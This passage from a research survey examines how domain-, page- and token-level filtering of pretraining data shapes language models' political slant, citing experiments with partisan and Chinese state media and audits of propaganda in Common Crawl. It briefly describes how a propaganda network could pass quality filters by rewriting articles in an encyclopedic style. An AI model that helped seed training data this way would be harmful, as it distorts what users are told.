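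Researchers could test this directly with little effort, because Gao and colleagues have published their models. The DCLM text they used includes many political sites. The Guardian's host supplies 0.207% of the documents, the third-largest share of any host, while HuffPost supplies 0.082%, Townhall 0.067% and Fox News 0.066%. Researchers could add each site's address to the start of the same political prompts and compare the answers with those given without an address. If the Guardian and Townhall addresses produced very different answers, a single score for the model's political leaning would hide most of what it had learned from each site.

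### Slant classifiers that recognize the publisher

Classifiers can also learn the identity of a site, even when their developers want them to judge only the text. The clearest example is *We Can Detect Your Bias*, in which researchers trained classifiers to label news articles as left, centre or right, using 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, and tested them on 1,200 articles from 12 of these outlets. The training data included other articles from the 12 outlets in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

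Google's language model BERT correctly identified the political leaning of 79.8% of the test articles when it had seen their outlets in training and 36.8% when it had not. An older type of network fell from 66.2% to 32.3%. The test articles were the same both times, so they can't explain the drop. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 41.7%, so neither classifier had learned anything useful about articles from new outlets.

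The researchers suspected that the classifiers were recognizing outlets, so they trained BERT to identify each article's outlet. It was right for 80.1% of articles, even though the researchers had removed the names of outlets and authors from the text. Always guessing the most common outlet would have been right about 10% of the time. Only about 3% of the articles had a different label from their outlet, so a classifier that recognized the outlets could label nearly all the articles correctly without learning what left-leaning or right-leaning writing looks like.

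Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop this. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to name the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article, and training adjusts BERT to make that harder. The other method uses groups of three articles: a starting article $a$, an article $p$ with the same leaning from a different outlet, and an article $n$ with a different leaning from the same outlet as $a$. It minimizes

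$$\max\big(D(a,p)-D(a,n)+\epsilon,\;0\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two articles in BERT's representation and $\epsilon$ is a margin. This pulls articles with the same leaning together and pushes articles from the same outlet apart if their leanings differ.

| What BERT used | Accuracy on unseen outlets |
|---|---|
| Article text, no remedy | 36.8% |
| Article text, adversarial training | 46.2% |
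| Article text, groups of three | 51.4% |
| Profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers, no article | 62.7% |
| Follower profiles and article text, groups of three | 72.0% |

Both remedies helped, but the best classifier that used only the text still got nearly half of the articles wrong. The second method also had few distinct articles to learn from. Articles $a$ and $n$ come from the same outlet and have different labels, so at least one of them must differ from the outlet's label. The dataset has only 1,080 such articles, so the team must have used each one more than 30 times on average to build its 35,017 groups. The follower profiles raised accuracy the most, but they describe the outlet rather than the article. A classifier that relies on them is partly a domain rule, and it did well here partly because the labels follow the outlets closely.

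These results are from 2020, and newer models may do better. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with human labels of political bias in news articles. GPT, which was given no training examples, agreed with the human labels most. It couldn't learn the link between outlets and labels from training examples, but it could still recognize an outlet and rely on what its pretraining text contained about that outlet's reputation. Agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out, so a test on unseen publishers is still needed.

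### Document filters that act on the site

A document filter can act as a hidden domain filter. If the text of a page reveals which site it came from, the filter can give all of that site's pages the same weight, even without access to the URL.

Developers commonly train slant classifiers on articles labeled with their outlet's slant. Suppose a developer uses such a classifier to remove right-leaning pages, and one site labeled "right" has 10 left-leaning, 50 neutral and 40 right-leaning articles. If the classifier recognizes the site on 80% of its pages, whatever their slant, and labels all of those "right", the filter removes 8 left-leaning, 40 neutral and 32 right-leaning articles. The developer may think all 80 were right-leaning.

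On sites that were not in its training data, such a filter may do no better than guessing. It would then work like a blocklist for well-known newspapers and remove pages from small sites more or less at random. In the older Dolma, a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text came from blogs and forums, so these errors could affect the two sides differently. Nobody seems to have measured this in a training corpus.

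Quality classifiers are not trained on political labels, but they can also learn to recognize sites. If the trusted collection contains many pages from a few publishers, their house style may raise a page's score regardless of its content. Baly and colleagues found that deleting names is not enough to prevent this, and removing formatting may not be either. When Mansour and Heckel removed all line breaks, lists and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, their classifier could still tell the two apart with 72% accuracy, down from 87%. Accuracy fell to 66% when a language model rewrote the text with as little formatting as possible.

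Better labels probably help more. Braghieri's raters judged each article without seeing the outlet's name, and most of the variation in their scores was within outlets, so recognizing the outlet is much less useful to a model trained on such scores. An article's slant correlates at about 0.55 with its outlet's average, while the fine-tuned Gemma's scores correlated at 0.76 with the raters' average scores. Gemma must therefore have learned a good deal from the articles themselves.

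A developer can check for a hidden domain filter in a few ways. The simplest is to keep all pages from some sites out of the classifier's training data and test it on those sites. Another is to compare its scores for the same news agency report on several sites, which should be almost equal if the classifier judges only the article. A third is to measure how much of the variation in scores lies between sites. If, for example, that share is 60% for the classifier's scores but 30% for human raters' scores of the same articles, the classifier is probably judging the publisher as well as the text.

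## Experiments that train models on partisan and state-controlled media

A newspaper's weight in a corpus matters politically only if its text changes a model's answers. Experiments give better evidence of this than the correlation between corpora and models, which doesn't prove it because the corpora studied so far are so alike. Researchers take copies of a trained model, train each copy further on text from different sources, and compare the answers. The copies start out identical, so any difference comes from the added text or from chance. None of these experiments filters a whole pretraining corpus, so they can show that text from these sources changes a model's answers, but not how much filtering would change them.

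### Left- and right-leaning news and Reddit posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers compiled six collections of text, with left, centre and right collections from both news sites and Reddit. They labelled news articles by their outlet's AllSides rating and Reddit posts by their forum's leaning, with non-political forums serving as the centre. This is selection by source, as in a domain rule. They used established media to test whether text that isn't openly hateful or toxic can still cause unwanted bias. To avoid creating hateful models, they also removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful.

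Two small models were trained further on each collection: GPT-2, which continues a text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. The left-leaning Reddit collection had about 800,000 short posts, or roughly 35 million tokens, and training could go through it up to 20 times.

The team then gave the models the Political Compass test. For RoBERTa, they followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" for the blank. GPT-2 wrote short responses, which another model classified as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement.

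Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly authoritarian) to −3.03 (mildly libertarian) on a scale from −10 to 10. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Leftward and rightward shifts probably partly cancel out in these averages. The 6.0-point shift from left-leaning Reddit posts means that the average size of the social shifts across the three Reddit collections must be at least 2.0, which is more than 1.60.

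Shifts of less than a point are hard to interpret on this test because rewording the question can move a score by more than that.

When Feng and colleagues split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. But RoBERTa was further left on economics when trained on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than when trained on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar shift with right-leaning news. The researchers suspect that the models picked up anti-establishment views about the economy from right-leaning communities. If so, a site's left or right label doesn't reliably predict its effect on every issue.

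Longer training and larger collections did not push RoBERTa to the extremes, and its economic score stayed close to the centre, possibly because the collections were politically mixed. Right-leaning outlets also publish many articles that don't lean right. This mixing might also help explain why training on news shifted the models less than training on Reddit did, although news and Reddit also differ in style and subject.

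The added text also affected how well the models detected hate speech and misinformation. The team trained the original RoBERTa and four of the partisan versions on both tasks. The table shows detection scores for hate speech against four groups and accuracy on misinformation from all sources.

| Further training on | Hate: Black people | Hate: LGBTQ+ people | Hate: white people | Hate: men | Misinformation |
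|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. The pattern isn't consistent, since the right-leaning Reddit version did worst on hate speech against men. On misinformation, no version improved on the original RoBERTa, which scored 88.8. Each side's models flagged misinformation more readily when it came from the other side's media than when it came from their own.

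Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9, which Feng and colleagues attribute to including several perspectives. This could be a reason to keep sources from both sides in a corpus, but combining several models often helps even when they don't differ politically.

### Selecting posts one at a time

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, selected text by source and then by content. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-leaning posts from Reddit forums. They then used Llama3-70B, a large open model, to score every post from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no political content, a 1 meant the opposite side's politics, and a 2 or 3 meant the intended side's politics. Filtering by domain alone would have kept the posts that scored 0 or 1.

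The final sets had 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. Llama3-70B wrote an instruction for each post, such as a request for an opinion, and the team fine-tuned two smaller models to produce the post in response. The models moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers.

Training on the posts without instructions worked much less well. That result is more relevant to filtering, because pretraining uses raw text. But a model trained on raw posts may get worse at answering a questionnaire, which could hide a change in its leaning. Agiza and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unscored posts from the same platforms, so it is unclear how much selecting individual posts contributed.

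### Scripted news and other Chinese state media

Left-leaning and right-leaning collections usually differ in topic as well as slant. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues separated the two more carefully by using the fact that Chinese authorities sometimes give newspapers scripted articles to print.

The team started with about a million articles that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. An earlier study by several of the same researchers had predicted that 5.6% of them followed a government script. The team paired scripted articles with other articles from the same state-controlled press that had the same broad topic, year and length. A third collection contained general Chinese web pages of similar length, excluding any that closely resembled state media.

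They then trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, on the three collections. Each copy received up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, or at most 33 million tokens in total. They then briefly trained every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. Each copy answered 144 Chinese prompts about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a copy trained only on the English instructions and picked the one more favourable to China.

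After training on just 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained copy was GPT-4o's pick for the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the added text had made no difference. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect and general web pages the smallest, but even these made the answers more favourable. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on non-scripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

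The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a copy that was only slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%. When GPT-4o rated the answers one at a time instead of in pairs, scripted news still had the largest effect. The main results also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect weakened when the team translated the later instruction-training data into Chinese, so training after pretraining can reduce the influence of a source.

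This experiment bears more directly than the others on the choice between filtering by site and by page, because the same newspapers print both scripted and non-scripted articles. A developer who dropped all 46 newspapers to remove the scripts would lose about 17 other articles for each scripted one. A document-level filter that recognized scripts could keep those other articles. But the non-scripted articles also made the model more favourable to the government, so removing only the scripts would leave some of the newspapers' influence. Dropping the newspapers makes more sense if the aim is to limit state influence in general, provided that the remaining Chinese text is less favourable to the government.

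### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They first picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of Chinese state media and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web. The models had probably seen this text in training.

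In the Llama experiment, scripted news had its strongest effect on Chinese prompts, with some effect on Japanese and less on Korean. If state media also influence commercial models, questions about China should therefore get more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. To test this, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language an answer had come from. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

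The team used language models as judges and found the same pattern in four commercial models, with a stronger effect in the larger ones (68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus). Questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

To see whether this extends beyond China, the team examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. They asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, using about 134 prompts per country. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the models were to answer more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, the language made little difference or the national language produced slightly less favourable answers.

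Factors other than state media could also explain these results. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even without government scripts, and general Chinese web text did make Llama somewhat more favourable. Censorship could also have removed criticism from the web before crawlers could collect it, and a filter can't restore it. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so the cross-country pattern alone doesn't show a cause. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive but argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them together. They ran the main audits between 2023 and early 2025, and replicated the phrase, language and cross-country results on newer models before publication.

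### Copies that a list of state domains would miss

A developer who wants to keep state media out of a corpus could block the domains of governments and state-controlled newspapers. Finding out how much state media text would remain requires searching for the text itself. Waight and colleagues did this with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl.

They searched for overlaps with two sets of articles. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles, out of about ten million, that the earlier study had traced to government scripts. These classifications are predictions and will include some errors. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries officially approved news.

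The team broke each document into overlapping runs of five words. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of documents $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs they share and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of runs in each. The team counted two documents as a match at a similarity of 0.2 or more. Two 400-word articles reach this level if they have a passage of 84 words in common. A page that contains a whole 400-word article also matches, even if the page is about 25 times as long. Ordinary deduplication would miss most such overlaps, just as it misses repeated donation appeals.

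To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs contained text copied from one document to the other or from a common source. The second assistant put the figure at 94.8%.

The search found more than 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a government domain or one of 3,383 Chinese news sites. The ten domains with the most matches supplied less than 1% of the total and included the websites of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction.

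About 7.6% of all the Chinese documents came from the listed sites. The table shows how blocking all these sites would affect a corpus of 100,000 documents, based on these figures and assuming that pages with missing web addresses follow the same pattern.

| | Documents | Matching state text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 100,000 | 1,640 | 1.64% |
| Removed by the list | 7,640 | 200 | 2.6% |
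| Left in the corpus | 92,360 | 1,440 | 1.56% |

Blocking more than 3,000 news sites would barely change the share of matching text, and about 97% of the removed pages would not match any state text in the search. These figures probably understate the list's benefit, because many of the non-matching pages are state-controlled news, which also made Llama more pro-government. The list is also incomplete, but no realistic list of news sites would include the machine manufacturer.

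Text matching finds these copies, but most of the matched pages are not reprints of state articles. When the research assistants compared the main subjects of paired documents, they most often found that at least one had no single subject, typically because the web page combined several pieces of content. Waight and colleagues conclude that some matches come from newspapers required to carry government scripts, but that the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet is probably the more common cause. A matched page may also quote an official statement in order to criticize it.

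A filter that removed every matching page would therefore delete a lot of unrelated text. Removing only the shared passages would lose less, and the Olmo 3 pipeline's step for removing repeated text might catch some of them. Matching also requires a collection of known state text to compare pages with, and most kinds of propaganda are harder to trace to a source.

American news has a milder version of the same problem, because agency reports and syndicated columns also appear on many sites. A domain list therefore controls which sites are included better than which texts are.

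### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

A domain list is much better at finding sites that publish propaganda under their own address. The Pravda network, for example, is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. For its April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) could search Common Crawl for the network's English-language site by web address, without analysing any text.

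The entire archive held 37 articles from this site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect, and DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to treat the domain as more valuable. The total is tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in a single crawl, but it could matter more on narrow subjects that few other sites cover. The auditors expect the articles to skew models' answers about Russian foreign policy, though they did not test this.

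The growth shows how quickly a blocklist can become outdated. A developer who ranked sites by their number of pages in November 2024 would have had no reason to notice this one. A network can also register new addresses, which a domain rule will allow until someone adds them to the blocklist. DFRLab did not test any blocklist, so it is unclear how often this happens. A document-level filter could in principle recognize the same articles at a new address, but only if their text differs clearly from ordinary news.

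Pages in the crawl don't necessarily end up in a model. To look for memorized text, the auditors gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue. Its training data end in December 2023, too early for most of the Pravda articles, so they tested older material:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
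| An article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| RRN, a site of the Russian Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles on sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages in the samples checked | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through such channels | Readable text | Almost word for word |

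The RRN result could mean that Meta filtered out the site, or that the model had seen the pages too rarely to memorize them. The Glassbridge articles were missing because the sites load them with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it stored the pages without any article text. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on JavaScript.

The model could recite the RT article, but it may have learned the text from other sites that copied it, in which case blocking RT's domain would not have kept the article out. To find out, the auditors would have had to search the archive for the article's text, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX.

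### From added text to filtered text

All these experiments further train a finished model on a concentrated set of partisan or state-controlled media, while a filter removes a small part of a very large pretraining mixture.

| Study | How the text was selected | Amount of added text | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | By outlet or forum | About 35 million tokens for left-leaning Reddit, up to 20 times | Further pretraining |
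| Agiza and colleagues | By platform, then post by post | 9,000 to 11,000 examples | Fine-tuning on instructions and answers |
| Waight and colleagues | By predicted link to a government script | Up to 33 million tokens | Further pretraining, then instructions |

These amounts are tiny compared with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The added text has so much influence because it comes last and is mixed with little or no other text. Waight and colleagues note of their own experiment that models tend to retain recent training text better than earlier text. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese that there was hardly any earlier Chinese text to offset the new articles. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among millions of others, many of which would repeat or contradict their claims.

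Removing text has a larger effect when it makes up more of the corpus's material on a topic. Suppose that 24% of the pages on a Chinese political topic match state media, and that 90% of these pages favour the government, compared with 40% of the others. The 24% figure is about the highest rate in the CulturaX search. A model that reflected all the pages in proportion would favour the government 52% of the time. Removing every matching page would lower this to 40%, but a domain list that caught only 12% of them would lower it to about 51%. If matching pages made up just 1.64% of the pages on the topic, removing all of them would change the result by less than one point.

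All of these percentages except the match rates and the 12% are invented, and real models don't simply average their training text. But the example shows why a filter could clearly affect a few topics and barely change the results of a general political questionnaire. It also shows why the 80% from the Llama experiment can't be used to estimate a filter's effect.

Training after pretraining can also hide a political difference. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted a language model's internal representations in partisan directions, both before and after it was trained into a chatbot. The same shift made the earlier version write partisan text, but the chatbot still wrote balanced text. If filtering leaves a similar trace inside a model, a test before chatbot training might detect a political difference that the chatbot's users would rarely see.

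## Experiments that compare coarse and fine filtering

The experiments with partisan text do not settle whether the size of the unit being filtered matters. Several teams have tested this in pretraining, but their goal was to build more capable models, and they did not look at politics. Their results still show how each kind of filter changes a corpus, and one team lists the newspapers whose share of the corpus rose or fell.

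### Whole sites or single pages

The closest comparison of domain-level and document-level filtering uses a method from Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*. They measured how well 90 open models predicted text from 9,841 websites. A site gets a high score if the models that predict its text well also tend to do well on benchmarks. The simplest version of the filter works purely by domain, taking all the text from the highest-scoring site, then the next, until there is enough for training. In a second version, a small classifier learns to tell pages of the chosen sites from other pages, then scores each page individually. With models of 160 million parameters, the page-level version did slightly better.

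*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions with other page filters on a larger scale. Each filter selected 30 billion tokens from the same pool of 300 billion, and the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on each selection. Their own filter, PreSelect, starts from six Llama models whose benchmark ranking is known. A page gets the top score if, in every pair of these models, the higher-ranked model also predicts the page better. A small classifier then learns to recognize such pages.

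The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks and the share of the selected text that came from the Guardian. The shares come from a list of the 15 largest sites for each filter, so where the Guardian is not on the list, the table gives an upper limit on its share.

| How the text was chosen | Average score | The Guardian's share |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.1 | 0.12% |
| Whole sites with the best scores | 28.6 | 1.12% |
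| Pages that resemble those sites' pages | 29.3 | at most 0.16% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 31.1 | at most 0.06% |
| DCLM's classifier | 31.2 | at most 0.23% |
| PreSelect | 33.4 | at most 0.16% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison between selecting whole sites and selecting pages, because both start from the same site scores. Judging pages added 0.7 points, but this is weak evidence that page-level selection is better. The page version did better on four of the seven benchmarks and worse on three, and most of its lead came from one test of easy science questions. PreSelect's lead of 4.8 points over whole-site selection is much larger, but PreSelect also scores text differently, so the lead can't be attributed to the unit of selection alone. On a wider set of 15 benchmarks, whole-site selection did no better than choosing pages at random (37.1 against 37.2).

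Neither paper tested the political leaning of its models. The Guardian's share is the nearest thing to a political result, and simple arithmetic explains it. If a site supplies a share $p_h$ of the pool, a fraction $r_h$ of its text passes the filter, and the filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the whole pool, the site's new share is

$$p'_h=p_h\,\frac{r_h}{k}.$$

Here $k$ is 0.1, and under a whole-site rule $r_h$ is either 0 or 1, so a site's share of the data either falls to zero or grows about tenfold. The shares of the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post all grew eight- or ninefold. HuffPost and NBC News each supplied 0.06% of the random sample, the same as the Washington Post, and would have been among the 15 largest sites if the rule had kept them. Neither was, so the rule apparently dropped both, and it seems to have dropped Wikipedia too.

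This looks more like chance than political preference, since several of the outlets on both sides of the cut lean left. But only about 1,500 sites remained in the selection, so a handful of decisions to keep or drop an outlet could change the balance of the news in a model's training data. A page filter changes a site's share more gradually. By the same formula, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept at most about 5% of the Guardian's text, compared with 10% of the text in the whole pool.

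Shum and colleagues also identified individual words that raise or lower a page's score. For the classifier trained on whole-site labels, the words that raised it most included "Archives", "Navigation", "Commenting" and "E-mail", while "Login" and "Subscription" were among those that lowered it. The classifier had learned a lot about website boilerplate, much as slant classifiers trained on outlet labels learn to recognize outlets. The team attributes this to the labels, which count every page of a chosen site as good.

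Words that lower a page's PreSelect score include "Published:", "Updated:", "By:", "COVID-19" and "coronavirus", so PreSelect may unintentionally remove news reports, especially coverage of the pandemic. DCLM's classifier gives lower scores to pages with "Posted", "Comments" and "blog". In the older Dolma, a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text came from blogs, so the classifier could shift a corpus to the left. But a page's score depends on all its words, and nobody has measured the political slant of what these classifiers remove.

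Benchmarks would probably not reveal such a shift. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) describes a much coarser domain rule that removed every page from 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the corpus's tokens. The models' benchmark results hardly changed, even on tests of recent and real-world facts, where news should help. A developer who chooses filters by benchmark score could therefore remove most professional journalism from a corpus and see no reason to restore it.

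### Copying a filter's mix of topics

A page filter favours some kinds of content over others and picks particular pages within each kind. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Organize the Web*. They use "domains" to mean topics and formats rather than websites, which were too numerous for their purpose. A sample of 200 billion tokens contained 14.7 million web domains with no more than a thousand documents each, and 18,500 larger ones.

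The team defined 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. A large Llama model labelled example pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. The researchers then ran two quality filters, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, and recorded how much of the selected text fell into each combination of topic and format. To copy a filter's mix, they took the same amount from each combination but chose the pages at random. If $q(c)$ is the share of combination $c$ after filtering and $p(x\mid c)$ is the chance of drawing page $x$ at random from that combination, the copy contains page $x$ with probability

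$$q(c)\,p(x\mid c).$$

The copy therefore reproduces the filter's effect on the mix of subjects and formats, but not its selection of individual pages. The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens from each version and averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks.

| Training text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Filter's mix of topics, random pages | 52.4 | 51.8 |
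| Filter's mix of formats, random pages | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Filter's mix of both, random pages | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| The filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Copying the mix of topics and formats recovered 84% of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. For FineWeb-Edu, the choice of individual pages therefore added little to the benchmark scores, though it still changed the training text a lot. On held-out text, the unfiltered model had a perplexity of 12.1 (lower means better prediction), compared with 12.9 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's mix and 14.7 for the one trained with the actual filter. About 70% of the rise came from choosing pages within each combination of topic and format. This is why Wettig and colleagues call document-level filtering "a far stronger intervention" on the training text than rebalancing topics and formats.

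Their tests did not cover politics, but that 70% figure is relevant to it. A filter can change the pages within a topic a great deal, possibly including their political slant, without the benchmarks showing it. The mix of topics and formats could also affect slant on its own, since slant varies with both.

Combining the two approaches gave a higher average score than using either alone. The team searched for the mix of topics and formats that would most improve two of the benchmarks. That mix alone averaged 54.6 across all nine benchmarks, and applying FineWeb-Edu's filter within each combination of topic and format raised the average to 56.2.

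The same design would work with websites in place of topics. Researchers could record how much text a page filter takes from each site, then take the same amount from each site at random. Any difference in slant between the two versions would come from selection within sites. Let $p_h$ and $q_h$ be site $h$'s share of documents before and after filtering, and $\ell_h$ and $\ell'_h$ its average slant before and after. The change in the corpus's average slant is then

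$$L'-L=\sum_h (q_h-p_h)\,\ell_h+\sum_h q_h\,(\ell'_h-\ell_h).$$

The first sum is the part that graded site weights could reproduce, and the second is the part that requires a page filter.

In the earlier example, a quality filter keeps 300 of a newspaper's 600 left-leaning pages and 100 of its 400 right-leaning pages. If we add a blog with 200 left-leaning and 800 right-leaning pages, and the filter keeps a tenth of each, the average slant of the two sites together moves from 0.20 to −0.28. Half of this change comes from the newspaper's larger share of the text, and the other half from the selection within the newspaper. Nobody seems to have measured these two effects on a real corpus, which would require a slant classifier and the filter's scores but no model training.

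### Filtering single tokens

Filters can also work on units much smaller than a page, such as lines containing menus or appeals. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because models small enough for the experiment have too little of that knowledge to test.

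The experiments used models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu. The document filter dropped every page that a classifier had marked as medical. The token filter kept the page and targeted only its medical tokens. One version let the model read these tokens but did not train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford compared the filters by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 1/30 as much as a model trained on document-filtered data and less than 1/7,000 as much as a model trained with medical tokens replaced. Both filters had a stronger effect on larger models.

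This measure may overstate the token filter's effectiveness, because that filter interferes directly with learning to predict medical words. The researchers therefore also tested the largest models with exams and open questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. On consumers' health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while the document filter had a weaker effect.

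The harm to biology performance was easier to see in how well the models predicted text. Using models of 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the strictness of both filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When a token-filtered model and a document-filtered model were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology text. A page on cell biology may contain one paragraph about a treatment, and a document filter can only keep or remove the whole page.

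None of the tests measured political leaning, and the advantage of small units may not carry over to slant. Some slant lies in single words. A token filter could hide "death tax" and leave the rest of the article, which is better than losing the whole page. But an article can also lean through what it leaves out, like a minimum-wage report that mentions lost jobs but not reduced poverty. A filter can't add what the report left out, and removing the sentence about jobs would reduce the slant but also take a relevant fact out of the corpus.

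Filtering by a larger unit, such as a whole site, is better when the slant is only visible across many pages. Suppose a newspaper reports every crime by an immigrant and few other crimes, always in neutral language. Each report would pass a token filter and a page filter, but someone rating the whole site would notice the pattern.

Rathi and Radford wanted the model to know as little medicine as possible, whereas a developer who wants a politically balanced model usually wants it to know the arguments of both sides. Removing every recognizably partisan phrase would make the model worse at explaining those arguments. Token filtering is better suited to narrower political goals, such as removing a donation appeal or a passage copied from a government script.

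### Doubts about page scores

A document-level filter relies on accurate scores, but a page's score can depend on its style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

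The rewritten pages scored higher on all three classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its scale of 0 to 5, and the averages of the other two rose by more than 0.4. FineWeb-Edu's scores increased in all 26 topics the researchers checked. At its usual threshold of 3, about 6% or 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted (the paper gives both figures). FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb, so if someone rewrote every page this way, the filter might accept nearly twice as much text.

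Some of the increase may be justified, because rewriting can make a confusing page clearer and remove leftover menus, which could make it more useful for teaching. But human ratings suggest that the scores are too high. Three people rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The classifier learned to imitate scores from this kind of model. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

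Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a language model on the rewritten pages or measure slant. If their result holds for political text, a partisan article in an encyclopedic tone is more likely to pass the filter than the same claims in a column or a forum post. This would favour publishers with a formal house style, whatever their politics. A propaganda network that already generates its articles with AI could also get past the filter easily by asking for this style. A list of blocked sites would exclude a listed network's articles regardless of style, although the network could still move to a new address.

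A page's language can also distort its score. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. The classifier was trained on English examples, so its scores for other languages mean little. Developers of English corpora usually remove other languages first, but anyone who used these scores to choose among the world's news sites would tend to favor non-English sites because of their language.

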